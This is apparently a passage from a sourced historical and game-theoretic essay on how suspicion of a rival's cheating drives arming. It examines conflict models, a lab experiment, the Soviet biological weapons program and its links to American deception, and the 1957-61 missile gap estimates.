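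In another model, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), two groups meet repeatedly and members sometimes misread the other side's behavior, which produces cycles of distrust and conflict. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds messages to this model. In its basic version, which has only normal groups and bad ones that always fight, messages that require no sacrifice from the sender convey nothing. A private message that does require a sacrifice can prevent some conflicts after a false alarm, but only if the sacrifice is large enough. When it is small, even a normal sender goes on to fight.

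Private reassurance does not shorten the conflicts that still break out, which end only when someone mistakes hostility for peace. If messages sometimes leak, one publicly known success can lead to permanent peace, and one publicly known failure to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favor private channels unless the public can be relied on to forgive after a single success.

### Tests in the laboratory

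In *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) had 160 people at the University of Birmingham play a version of the game once, in anonymous pairs, for real money. The computer made 10 percent of them aggressive, 40 percent fairly aggressive and 50 percent normal. Aggressive players always earned more by arming. The instructions called the choices X and Y and did not mention weapons. Khan varied whether the multiplier condition held and whether players could send each other messages in their own words before playing, with 40 players in each of the four combinations.

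| Players who armed, out of 40 | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier condition does not hold | 22 | 3 |
| Multiplier condition holds | 26 | 3 |

Without messages, the theory allows half the players to stay unarmed in the first row and none in the second. The actual difference was four people, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Khan suggests that players may not have followed the long chain of beliefs about beliefs that the contagion requires. The incentive to arm was also weak. A normal player who had followed the chain far enough to expect the other two groups to arm, but no one else, stood to gain about eight pence by arming too. The experiment therefore does not support the full contagion, but it is not strong evidence against it.

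Messages had a large effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance. The result does not confirm the three-way arrangement, however, because players could write whatever they liked rather than having to choose between "Hawk" and "Dove". Each group of 40 included four aggressive players, who would have earned more by arming whatever their partners did. Only three people armed, so at least one aggressive player gave up money. Self-interest as the model defines it cannot explain that choice. Some players may have kept their word or cared what their partners earned.

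Khan also reviews earlier experiments with related games. Abbink and de Haan let players destroy each other's earnings, with nothing to gain except safety from the same treatment. They found little spite but a significant fear of it, which resembles the fear of rare hawks. Results on communication are less consistent. Charness found that messages sent before choosing helped players to cooperate. Clark and colleagues found that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to make a particular choice regardless of his own, as governments do when they ask a rival to disarm. Khan's own players earned only about £7 each on average, so they had far less to lose by trusting a stranger than a government has by trusting a rival.

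## Reason or excuse: the Soviet biological weapons program

From 1975 until at least 1992, the Soviet Union broke a treaty that banned biological weapons. Soviet security officers told the scientists who made the weapons that the United States was breaking the treaty too, but the American program they described did not exist. If Soviet leaders believed it did, a false suspicion may have produced one of the largest treaty violations on record. If they did not, they may have been hawks in the sense of Baliga and Sjöström's model, who would have armed even against an honest rival. Leaders, managers and laboratory scientists heard different things about the Americans, so some may have believed in the American program while others did not.

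### Renunciation and expansion

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons program. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. Britain, which had also given up its weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

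Soviet work on biological weapons went back to 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had such a program. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the program. Other sources give different dates for the expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) puts the decision between 1969 and 1971, while *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) dates Brezhnev's secret decree to 1973.

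The convention was not yet in force on any of these dates. Soviet leaders may have thought that Nixon was lying about his renunciation, but they could not have thought that the United States was cheating on a treaty. That belief could have caused only the later decision to continue the program after March 1975. Historians know much more about why Moscow expanded the program than about whether anyone reconsidered it when the convention took effect.

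The expanded program was meant to apply genetic engineering to weapons, for example by making bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health ran some of the facilities. Others belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that the government created in 1973. Smithson explains in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that many Biopreparat plants hid their military purpose by also making medicines and veterinary products for sale. She estimates that the whole program employed about 65,000 people, roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat.

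By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The outside world had one strong hint of this in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Soviet government covered up the cause.

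### The American deception

Some of the false information about an American program came from the United States itself. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading reports about American research on chemical and biological weapons, hoping to send Soviet scientists in the wrong direction. In *Cold War Stories*, Ramsay relays an account of one such operation, code-named SHOCKER. In 1959 the FBI arranged for an army sergeant named Cassidy to attract the interest of a Soviet naval attaché. Cassidy worked as a double agent for two decades, and his reports exaggerated the American chemical weapons program and pointed Soviet chemists toward a dead end.

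Another channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence (GRU) officer who secretly worked for the Americans. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever in using him. After Nixon's announcement, the messages to Moscow began to include the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says the rest of the government knew nothing about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

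The false reports therefore reached Moscow before the Central Committee approved the expansion, early enough to have helped cause it. Ramsay suggests that the deception led Soviet leaders to think the United States was violating the convention, which encouraged them to violate it as well. But the messages ended before the convention existed, so they cannot have reported a violation of it. At most, they left Soviet leaders believing in a hidden American program, which those leaders would have seen as cheating once the convention took effect.

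Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the two leading historians of the program, discussed the deception in a long joint history in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quotes them as calling the deception "a horrendous mistake". The Bangor Daily News quotes their judgment that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years after the book, Leitenberg wrote in testimony to Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention on a massive scale.

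The 2014 statement is compatible with the earlier claim, although it sounds like a reversal. A government that has already decided to build biological weapons still has to choose which ones and how many, and a report that the enemy is making anthrax could affect that choice. In that case, the deception would have made the violation worse without causing it. The joint history presents this only as a possibility, and for only one weapon among many.

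### What the scientists heard

Ken Alibek joined Biopreparat in 1975 as a 25-year-old military doctor, later became its first deputy chief, and then defected to the United States. At his first post, near the town of Omutninsk, a KGB officer called in the recruits one at a time. The officer told Alibek that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty against biological weapons, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek replied that he believed this too. The meeting took five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

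All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings about a supposed American biological weapons program. The officers said this program obliged the Soviet Union to have one too. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred scientists from the program, describes four levels of clearance. Most newcomers began with what looked like ordinary research on bacteria or viruses. Those who reached the second level learned that the research had a military use, which gave them their first reason to object, and at the same time heard that its only purpose was to defend the country against an aggressive American program. At the third level they learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they received details of particular weapons.

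None of these people decided whether the Soviet Union would keep the treaty. At most, their belief helped sustain the violation by making the work easier to accept, and even this effect is hard to separate from other influences. The scientists received good pay, access to special shops and the chance of awards, and many who objected in private feared what would happen if they tried to leave. After four months at Omutninsk, Alibek tried to leave by having his father, a wounded veteran, write to the defense minister, who politely refused. Alibek felt trapped, then flattered that the minister considered him indispensable, and he threw himself into the work. He does not mention the American threat in his account of this change.

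### What the leaders knew

Leitenberg bases his 2014 conclusion on three kinds of evidence. In 2006 researchers obtained a set of Central Committee papers on the program, none of which mentions the American deception. Soviet intelligence never found a site in the United States where a secret program might have been under way. Leitenberg also interviewed former officials from the Foreign Ministry and the staff of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, as well as senior scientists and managers.

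The papers are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they date from 1986 to 1992. Officials writing 15 years after the decision had little reason to mention what a double agent had reported before it. Records from 1970 and 1971 could settle the matter, but Zilinskas says all documents from the time of the decision remain secret. The interviews are stronger evidence, since several people in a position to know did not support the idea that the deception mattered. But very few officials knew the full story, and those who talked to Leitenberg were recalling events at least 20 years old.

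Zilinskas emphasizes belief more than his co-author, Leitenberg, does. In his 2016 paper he calls Soviet distrust of Nixon's order "an important factor" in Moscow's decisions. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Soviet leaders could have distrusted Nixon without the FBI's help. But Zilinskas's evidence that the leaders themselves were distrustful is thin. In one of his examples, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 as they were becoming cancer research centers. Journalists from several countries had watched the Americans dispose of the weapons, but Petrovsky complained that his visit had been superficial, and a reporter wondered whether the Soviet party suspected that the research was continuing. Perhaps it did, but a government that had just expanded its own program also had good reason not to appear convinced.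 The decision to expand had probably already been made, so Petrovsky's impressions cannot explain it.

The best sign that Soviet leaders took an American program seriously is a secret decree from August 1967, before Nixon's announcement. According to Garthoff, whom Zilinskas quotes, the decree reviewed the evidence for a large and successful American effort in chemical and biological weapons and called for matching Soviet preparations. Garthoff could not obtain the decree and found only an entry for it in an archive index. The belief was correct at the time, since the United States still had its program.

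The timing of the Soviet expansion is evidence against the view that fear of the Americans drove it. In the late 1960s, when the American program was real, the Soviet program stagnated, and one of its scientists later said that the military command had considered closing it. The great expansion came after the United States had publicly renounced its biological weapons and begun to destroy them. A government moved mainly by fear of American biological weapons would more likely have done the reverse. The timing isn't conclusive, because genetic engineering was emerging in the same years and could have made a small hidden American program look more dangerous than the large old one.

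It is also unclear whether the leaders heard what their own spies knew. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and the GRU must have known from raw intelligence that the American program was over, but they may not have passed this on. The GRU often gave the General Staff exaggerated figures for American forces, and the generals used them to win money from the Politburo. Some Politburo members may therefore have sincerely believed in an American program that their intelligence chiefs knew had ended. Zilinskas infers this from how the system usually worked, and no document shows that it happened in this case.

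Surviving records show that by the 1980s Soviet leaders knew about their own violation and worried about exposure. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, has published translations of some of these records. They show that the foreign minister, the defense minister and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, all knew of the concealment and discussed how to manage it. In November 1986 the Politburo was considering a plan to destroy its weapons stocks but keep the rest of the program. Talks on a chemical weapons treaty had prompted the discussion because such a treaty might bring foreign inspectors to Soviet plants.

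In late 1989 the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain, and the American and British governments began pressing Mikhail Gorbachev to shut the program down. Zaikov described the program to Gorbachev in a memorandum of May 15, 1990, and said that the United States was doing the same. The program was almost two decades old by then, so this charge can only have helped to sustain or excuse it. Gorbachev could hardly use the charge as a public excuse while he was denying to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that the Soviet Union had a program at all.

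### The managers and the visit of 1991

Biopreparat's managers knew more than the scientists below them, and Alibek says they shared the official view of the Americans. Of Nixon's announcement he writes, "We didn't believe a word". He was only 19 in 1969, so this is evidence of what people in the program came to think, not of what the leaders thought when they expanded it. He also had a reason to present himself as a believer, since it makes his 17 years in the program easier to understand. He isn't always reliable, either. He describes plans to put anthrax on SS-18 missiles aimed at American cities, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile.

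Alibek's account suggests that the Soviet program's managers did not keep asking what the Americans were doing. Managers who feared an American program would be expected to ask. In late 1991 he attended a briefing at army headquarters where a GRU officer displayed satellite photographs of four American sites and pointed out suspicious buildings. Alibek was stunned that he had never heard any of this before, since he had been Biopreparat's second-ranking official for more than three years and the program supposedly existed to match the Americans.

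The briefing was for 13 Soviet officials and scientists who were about to inspect the four sites, following an American and British visit to Soviet laboratories in January 1991. Alibek, who had lobbied for closing the Soviet program, now wondered whether he had been wrong. Another member of the group told him that Biopreparat's director, Yury Kalinin, had specifically asked for evidence that the Americans were making weapons.

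The Soviet visitors began in December at Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the center of the American program. The officers asked to see a round structure that the GRU had identified as a chamber for testing weapons, and found a pile of gray powder inside. The hosts said it was salt for icy roads, and the Soviet colonel leading the military group tasted it and agreed. Another officer climbed on a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles. Alibek noticed that the Americans had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet program had about two thousand.

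The layout of Dugway Proving Ground in Utah worried him because it resembled a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan. But he saw no animals or cages, and the doors were rusty. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, he found cracking insulation on the old waste tanks and a notebook dated 1973 on a dusty floor. The former bomb-filling plant had become a civilian medical laboratory. One colonel stopped the bus to climb a water tower and check that it was not something else. The last stop was a vaccine institute in Pennsylvania, where the visitors found no evidence of a military past.

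Alibek came home convinced that the United States had no offensive program. Several of the officers were not persuaded, and one had complained during the trip that the Americans were hiding everything. Kalinin and a colleague then attached a summary to the delegation's ten-page report, claiming that its observations proved that the Americans had a weapons program. The report went to the Kremlin with a recommendation from the army's biological weapons directorate to continue offensive research. Alibek resigned from Biopreparat and defected later in 1992.

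The 1991 visit came close to testing whether the managers would continue the program without its supposed justification. Kalinin asked for evidence of guilt before the trip and reported it afterward, although the observations in the report did not support him. His claim looks much more like an excuse than a fear. The story comes from Alibek, who by then despised Kalinin, but it fits what happened next. According to Leitenberg, the officials who had run the program for decades advised Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, to continue it in January 1992.

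The visit is less useful as a test of the leaders, because the Kremlin received Kalinin's summary along with the delegation's findings. Yeltsin banned offensive work by decree that April, but he had other reasons, since the Americans had already forced him to admit publicly that the program existed. Biopreparat had shut down its production lines on Gorbachev's orders before any Soviet official inspected Fort Detrick. In both cases the pressure came from exposure and foreign demands, and there is no sign that the leaders had changed their minds about the Americans.

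Alibek later concluded that the most senior officials must have known all along that there was no serious American program after 1969, and had kept up the fiction to give their own people a sense of urgency. He wasn't one of those officials, so he was inferring what they knew. In his view, the Soviet program began in fear and insecurity and had long since become "a hostage to Kremlin politics".

### Other reasons to break the treaty

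The explanation that has the most support from insiders concerns science funding rather than fear of an American program. From the 1930s until 1964, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and later Khrushchev, suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union, and Soviet biology fell far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young biochemist with access to Brezhnev, wanted to catch up with the West. In 1970 or early 1971 he is said to have sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging it to develop biological weapons with the new techniques. According to a remark that may be apocryphal, he reasoned that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered him the program's most influential advocate.

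Ovchinnikov's argument did involve the Americans. Zilinskas supposes that he warned officials that the US Defense Department was likely to use genetic engineering to create new germs. If so, he was warning about what a rival with better science might do later, not about present cheating. Inspections of Fort Detrick would have done little to address that warning, because the American lead in genetics was real and lawful.

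Yefim Smirnov, the general who had long directed the program, believed biological weapons would dominate future battlefields, but most of the top command thought nuclear weapons had made them secondary. With thousands of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could deter a biological attack even without biological weapons of its own. It therefore had less to lose by complying while its rival cheated, which would have raised its trust threshold if its leaders preferred mutual compliance at all.

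Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems, sprayers and small bombs carried by aircraft, could not reach the continental United States. He infers that the weapons were for use against Europe and NATO forces there, or against China, with which Soviet troops had fought border clashes in 1969. The program therefore does not look like a copy of an American threat. The weapons' short range does not rule out fear of the United States as a motive, however, since they could have been used to respond to an attack by American forces in Europe.

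The convention also made cheating easy. It had no inspectors, and satellite images showed little of what went on inside a plant. No senior scientist defected to the West until 1989. The United States was dismantling its own arsenal, so a Soviet program that stayed hidden would have no American counterpart. Smithson cites Kalinin's explanation that the weapons offered an advantage of surprise at a tiny fraction of the price of other weapons.

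If Kalinin was speaking for the leadership, Soviet leaders were in a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the Americans were honest might have encouraged them to cheat, because American honesty made a secret program valuable. But the weak treaty is better seen as an opportunity than as a motive. Many other governments signed the same convention, with the same poor chance of detecting a cheater, and built nothing comparable.

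Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they have not been able to determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against. However, the evidence suggests that the leaders' belief in American cheating did not cause the violation. The program began long before the supposed American deceit, grew when the real American threat shrank, and had powerful supporters with other aims. The missing records of 1970 and 1971 could still change this judgment.

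### Closed laboratories and new accusations

In September 1992 Russia signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain, agreeing to open its military biological facilities to visitors. Leitenberg describes how Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The negotiators wanted to settle definitions and procedures before anyone visited a military site, and they demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The Biopreparat and agricultural institutes opened as they accepted Western money to convert to civilian work. The Defense Ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and he said there was no way of knowing whether they were continuing an offensive program.

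Moscow began accusing the United States over biological weapons in 1949 and continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its most famous charge was that American forces had used biological weapons in the Korean War. Leitenberg considers all the Soviet charges of American use to be fabrications. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) catalogs later claims by Russian ministries and media that the United States was running an offensive program in laboratories around the world. These claims often focused on Georgia, and some alleged that the United States was attacking Russia with disease from there.

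The campaign intensified with the invasion of Ukraine. On March 6, 2022, Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that it had evidence of the hurried cleanup of an American-funded military biological program there (Pollack 2022, *In the pages of the Nonproliferation Review*). Alvira (2022) traces the charge to a real program that used American money to help Ukraine turn Soviet-era weapons laboratories into public health facilities.

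Later that year Russia took the accusation to the UN Security Council. It was the first state to do so under Article VI of the convention, which lets a party complain that another has broken the treaty. The council did not approve the investigation Russia wanted, but *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* points out that Russia kept adding new charges, so the United States and Ukraine could never finish answering them. According to *Diplomacy disrupted*, the treaty's members spent more than three hours of their 2022 review conference discussing the allegations, which contributed to a meager final document.

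In its compliance report of April 2022, the US State Department assessed that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program and is violating the convention, and later reports have repeated this finding. Outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind it while Russia's military laboratories remain closed. American officials said in 2022 that Russia was accusing others to divert attention from its own violations, which would make Russia's charge an excuse.

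No public evidence shows what Russian leaders believe about the laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine. Some may have come to believe stories that their own government invented, especially since many of them heard the same thing from the KGB early in their careers. Zilinskas notes that the argument has hardly changed since the 1970s: the Americans closed their weapons laboratories and then hid the work in universities and companies. It is also not known whether such beliefs help sustain whatever the Defense Ministry's laboratories are doing. They cannot be the original reason for the secrecy, because the ministry was already keeping foreign inspectors out of its laboratories before the United States began paying to convert laboratories in Ukraine.

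## A false alarm without a treaty: the missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. In mid-1961 it had four ICBM launchers. The episode shows how a false belief about a rival's hidden strength can drive a state to arm, but not how such a belief leads a state to break an agreement, because no treaty limited these missiles. Satellites revealed how wrong the estimates were, and the United States has since declassified many of them, so historians can study whether better observation corrects such a belief and whether correcting it reverses the decisions it prompted.

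### From bombers to missiles

The forecasts grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. Its analysts estimated future Soviet production from the size of the factory, the number of shifts and the rate at which aircraft workers usually get faster. By 1956 the official forecast was that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

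CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, for example, but none ending in 25 to 29, and concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten, as the Air Force had assumed. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

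The two agencies were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Both could now agree that there were few Soviet bombers, because Moscow seemed to have chosen missiles instead. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. Analysts could keep assuming that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American bombers on the ground.

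In November 1957 a government committee under H. Rowan Gaither reported to President Dwight Eisenhower on the danger of nuclear attack. In the JFK Library's 2011 panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kaplan says the committee predicted a year of maximum danger, which he believes was 1961. The committee warned that by then Soviet missiles might be able to destroy so much of the American force in a surprise attack that the United States could not retaliate in strength.

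The government's official forecasts were the National Intelligence Estimates. All the intelligence agencies produced them jointly, and any agency that disagreed could add a footnote. The December 1957 estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968. Later estimates usually counted launchers rather than missiles, because a missile without a launcher is of little use in a war.

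| Estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
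| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The actual numbers come from a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 are in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts only two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960. The first American ICBM, the Atlas D, became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one.

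### Counting missiles nobody had seen

The agencies based these numbers on what the Soviet Union could build and what it probably wanted. For the February 1960 estimate, which is in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would almost certainly be enough to severely damage the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force. Only a crash program could produce so many, and they saw no sign of one. They therefore predicted a smaller force that would still deter the United States and permit a preemptive attack. Parkinson and Potter add that the low end of the forecast matched the output of one missile factory and the high end matched the output of two.

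The drafters knew this evidence was weak. According to the August estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies had too little direct evidence to determine the scale of the program and could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. The CIA (1961) acknowledged the following June that its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence than its bomber figures did.

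Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that his analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They could have waited for better evidence on a less important weapon, but they felt the ICBM was too dangerous for that. A government that fears disaster if it underestimates its rival will act on weak evidence, just as a state that expects disaster if it alone complies with a treaty will cheat on a weaker suspicion that its rival is cheating.

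The lack of sightings was evidence too, but the agencies disagreed about what it meant. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range, classed four sites as possible and 12 as undetermined, and rated the rest doubtful or negative. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had found signs of work on that scale. The Army's intelligence chief argued in a footnote to the August estimate that dismissing such negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Most of his colleagues decided, in the words of the CIA's review, that absence of evidence "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment".

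A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of absence when it has covered more ground. If the Soviet Union had scattered 160 launchers at random over the likely areas in 20 groups of eight, American aircraft that had photographed a tenth of those areas would have had a 12 percent chance of missing every group (0.9 to the 20th power). If they had photographed half, the chance would have been about one in a million.

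### Blind spots, boasts and budgets

From 1956 the best pictures came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It photographed the test ranges well but missed most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control, including a ban on nuclear tests. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended for good on May 1, 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a plane whose planned route would have revealed launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya.

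Khrushchev exploited this ignorance. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. The historian Timothy Naftali, another member of the JFK Library panel, thinks Khrushchev bluffed because he knew the Soviet Union was behind and feared that the United States would take advantage. A third panelist, the historian John Prados, points out that Khrushchev also had a spy, an American colonel on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, who could read the estimates and report whether the bluff was working.

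The Air Force had a strong interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles, which meant a larger budget for American missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gained from low estimates. SAC's intelligence officers made the most extreme claims, saying in briefings that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In the 1970s, the outside reviewers known as Team B also treated missing evidence as a sign of Soviet concealment.

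Politicians heard mostly the higher figures. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, was preparing to run for president. In the summer of 1958 he took Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Atlas missile maker Convair, to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Lanphier insisted that the Soviet Union must have tested far more than the six ICBMs the CIA had detected, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. He was right that so few tests contradicted the forecast of hundreds of missiles, but the CIA had counted the tests correctly and the forecast was wrong.

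John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in his 1958 Senate race and his 1960 presidential race. Eisenhower denied that there was a gap but could not explain how he knew, because Congress had not heard of the U-2. In January 1961, Eisenhower told Congress that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap looked like another, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day finds that Kennedy was aware of the intelligence after July 1960, but argues that he could legitimately side with the Air Force as long as nobody had proof that Siberia held no missiles. As president, Kennedy joked in a conversation he secretly recorded that he was among those who had spread the myth, "a patriotic and misguided man".

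The table gives a rough idea of how much these causes contributed. The CIA had no bomber budget to defend, yet its August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 146 launchers too high. The Air Force's forecast was only 50 higher than the CIA's. Even the Army and Navy, which had reason to guess low, were 46 too high. Most of the near-term error therefore came from two things the agencies shared, very little evidence and a firm belief that Moscow wanted a large force quickly. Secrecy alone cannot explain the error, because British intelligence made more accurate ICBM estimates from much the same evidence. The services' interests probably mattered more in the forecasts for 1963, where the Air Force's figure was nearly twice the CIA's.

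Those interests also affected how the services treated new evidence. In February 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers in mid-1961. After the search found no launch sites, they cut their estimate to 50, while the Air Force raised its own from 185 to 200. The services' rivalry over money had not changed, so it cannot explain why the Army and Navy lowered their estimate, though it may have made the change easier.

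Khrushchev's boasts and Kennedy's campaign probably mattered less to the secret estimates. The forecast of 500 missiles came more than a year before the announcement of mass production and three years before the presidential election. The boasts made the forecasts easier to believe, and the campaign spread them to voters. In its review, the CIA said that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but did not cause it, and blamed Soviet successes in space and public comparisons with American plans. However, the agency was judging its own work, and those comparisons needed a figure for Soviet missiles, which often came from the estimates.

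### What the satellites settled

In August 1960 a satellite of the CIA's Corona program dropped a capsule of film with more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced. These first pictures showed no deployed missiles, but they covered too little ground to prove that none existed. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax, but he was a single source who could have been lying or mistaken. The June estimate was lower but still gave a majority figure of 50 to 100.

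That summer the agencies used clearer satellite pictures to identify two ICBM complexes and rule out many suspected ones. The pictures were easier to interpret because launch sites in the field looked much like those at the test ranges. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. In a new estimate on September 21, available in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

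The September estimate also explained what had gone wrong. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Around 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts had watched the tests continue and assumed that mass deployment would follow. They had been right about shorter-range Soviet missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. The new pictures confirmed that about 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles were ready.

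Within 13 months of the first successful satellite, observation had therefore corrected the belief for most of the government, though not completely. The new range was still at least two and a half times the true number of four, which Prados notes never appeared in any estimate. The Air Force continued to insist there were about 50 launchers. But the majority's new forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125, included the actual 91. Launch sites took well over a year to build, so satellites could photograph part of the future force under construction.

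The public took longer to change its mind. Eisenhower's denials had persuaded few people. According to Preble's *Missile Gap*, public concern receded only after October 1961, when Kennedy's officials announced that American strength was overwhelming.

### The missiles America built anyway

Early in 1961 Kennedy sped up construction of Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. His administration did not reverse these decisions when the gap disappeared. Kaplan says leading officials understood by about March 1961 that the United States was ahead. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, settled the final size of the Minuteman force after that. Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that SAC wanted 10,000 Minutemen, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and the White House 600. McNamara chose 1,000, and when Kennedy asked why, he said that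 was "all I can get the Chiefs down to."

In a 1967 speech summarized by Weapons and Warfare, McNamara gave another reason. He argued that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but had the technology and industry to build many more, and that the United States, unsure of Soviet intentions, had to insure itself against that possibility. The satellites had shown that the Soviet Union was not ahead, but they could not show whether it would get ahead later. His new reason supported much the same missile program as the old one.

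Historians disagree about how much of the American build-up the missile gap caused. Prados says the gap's disappearance led the government to cut back Minuteman and reorganize nuclear planning. Kaplan sees the 1,000 missiles as a concession to keep peace with the generals while McNamara canceled more than a dozen of their other programs. Naftali also emphasizes politics, along with the fear that a new Soviet effort could leave the United States behind in four years. These accounts are partly compatible, because 1,000 missiles was fewer than the military wanted and more than the White House wanted.

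The gap almost certainly helped start or accelerate some programs. Bird and Bird say that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to begin or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. But those successes were real, and they would have alarmed Americans even if the estimates had been accurate. Nobody can say how many missiles the United States would have built without the false forecasts. It is clearer that correcting the forecasts didn't bring the program down to the White House's own figure; by then the missiles had supporters in the military and a second justification.

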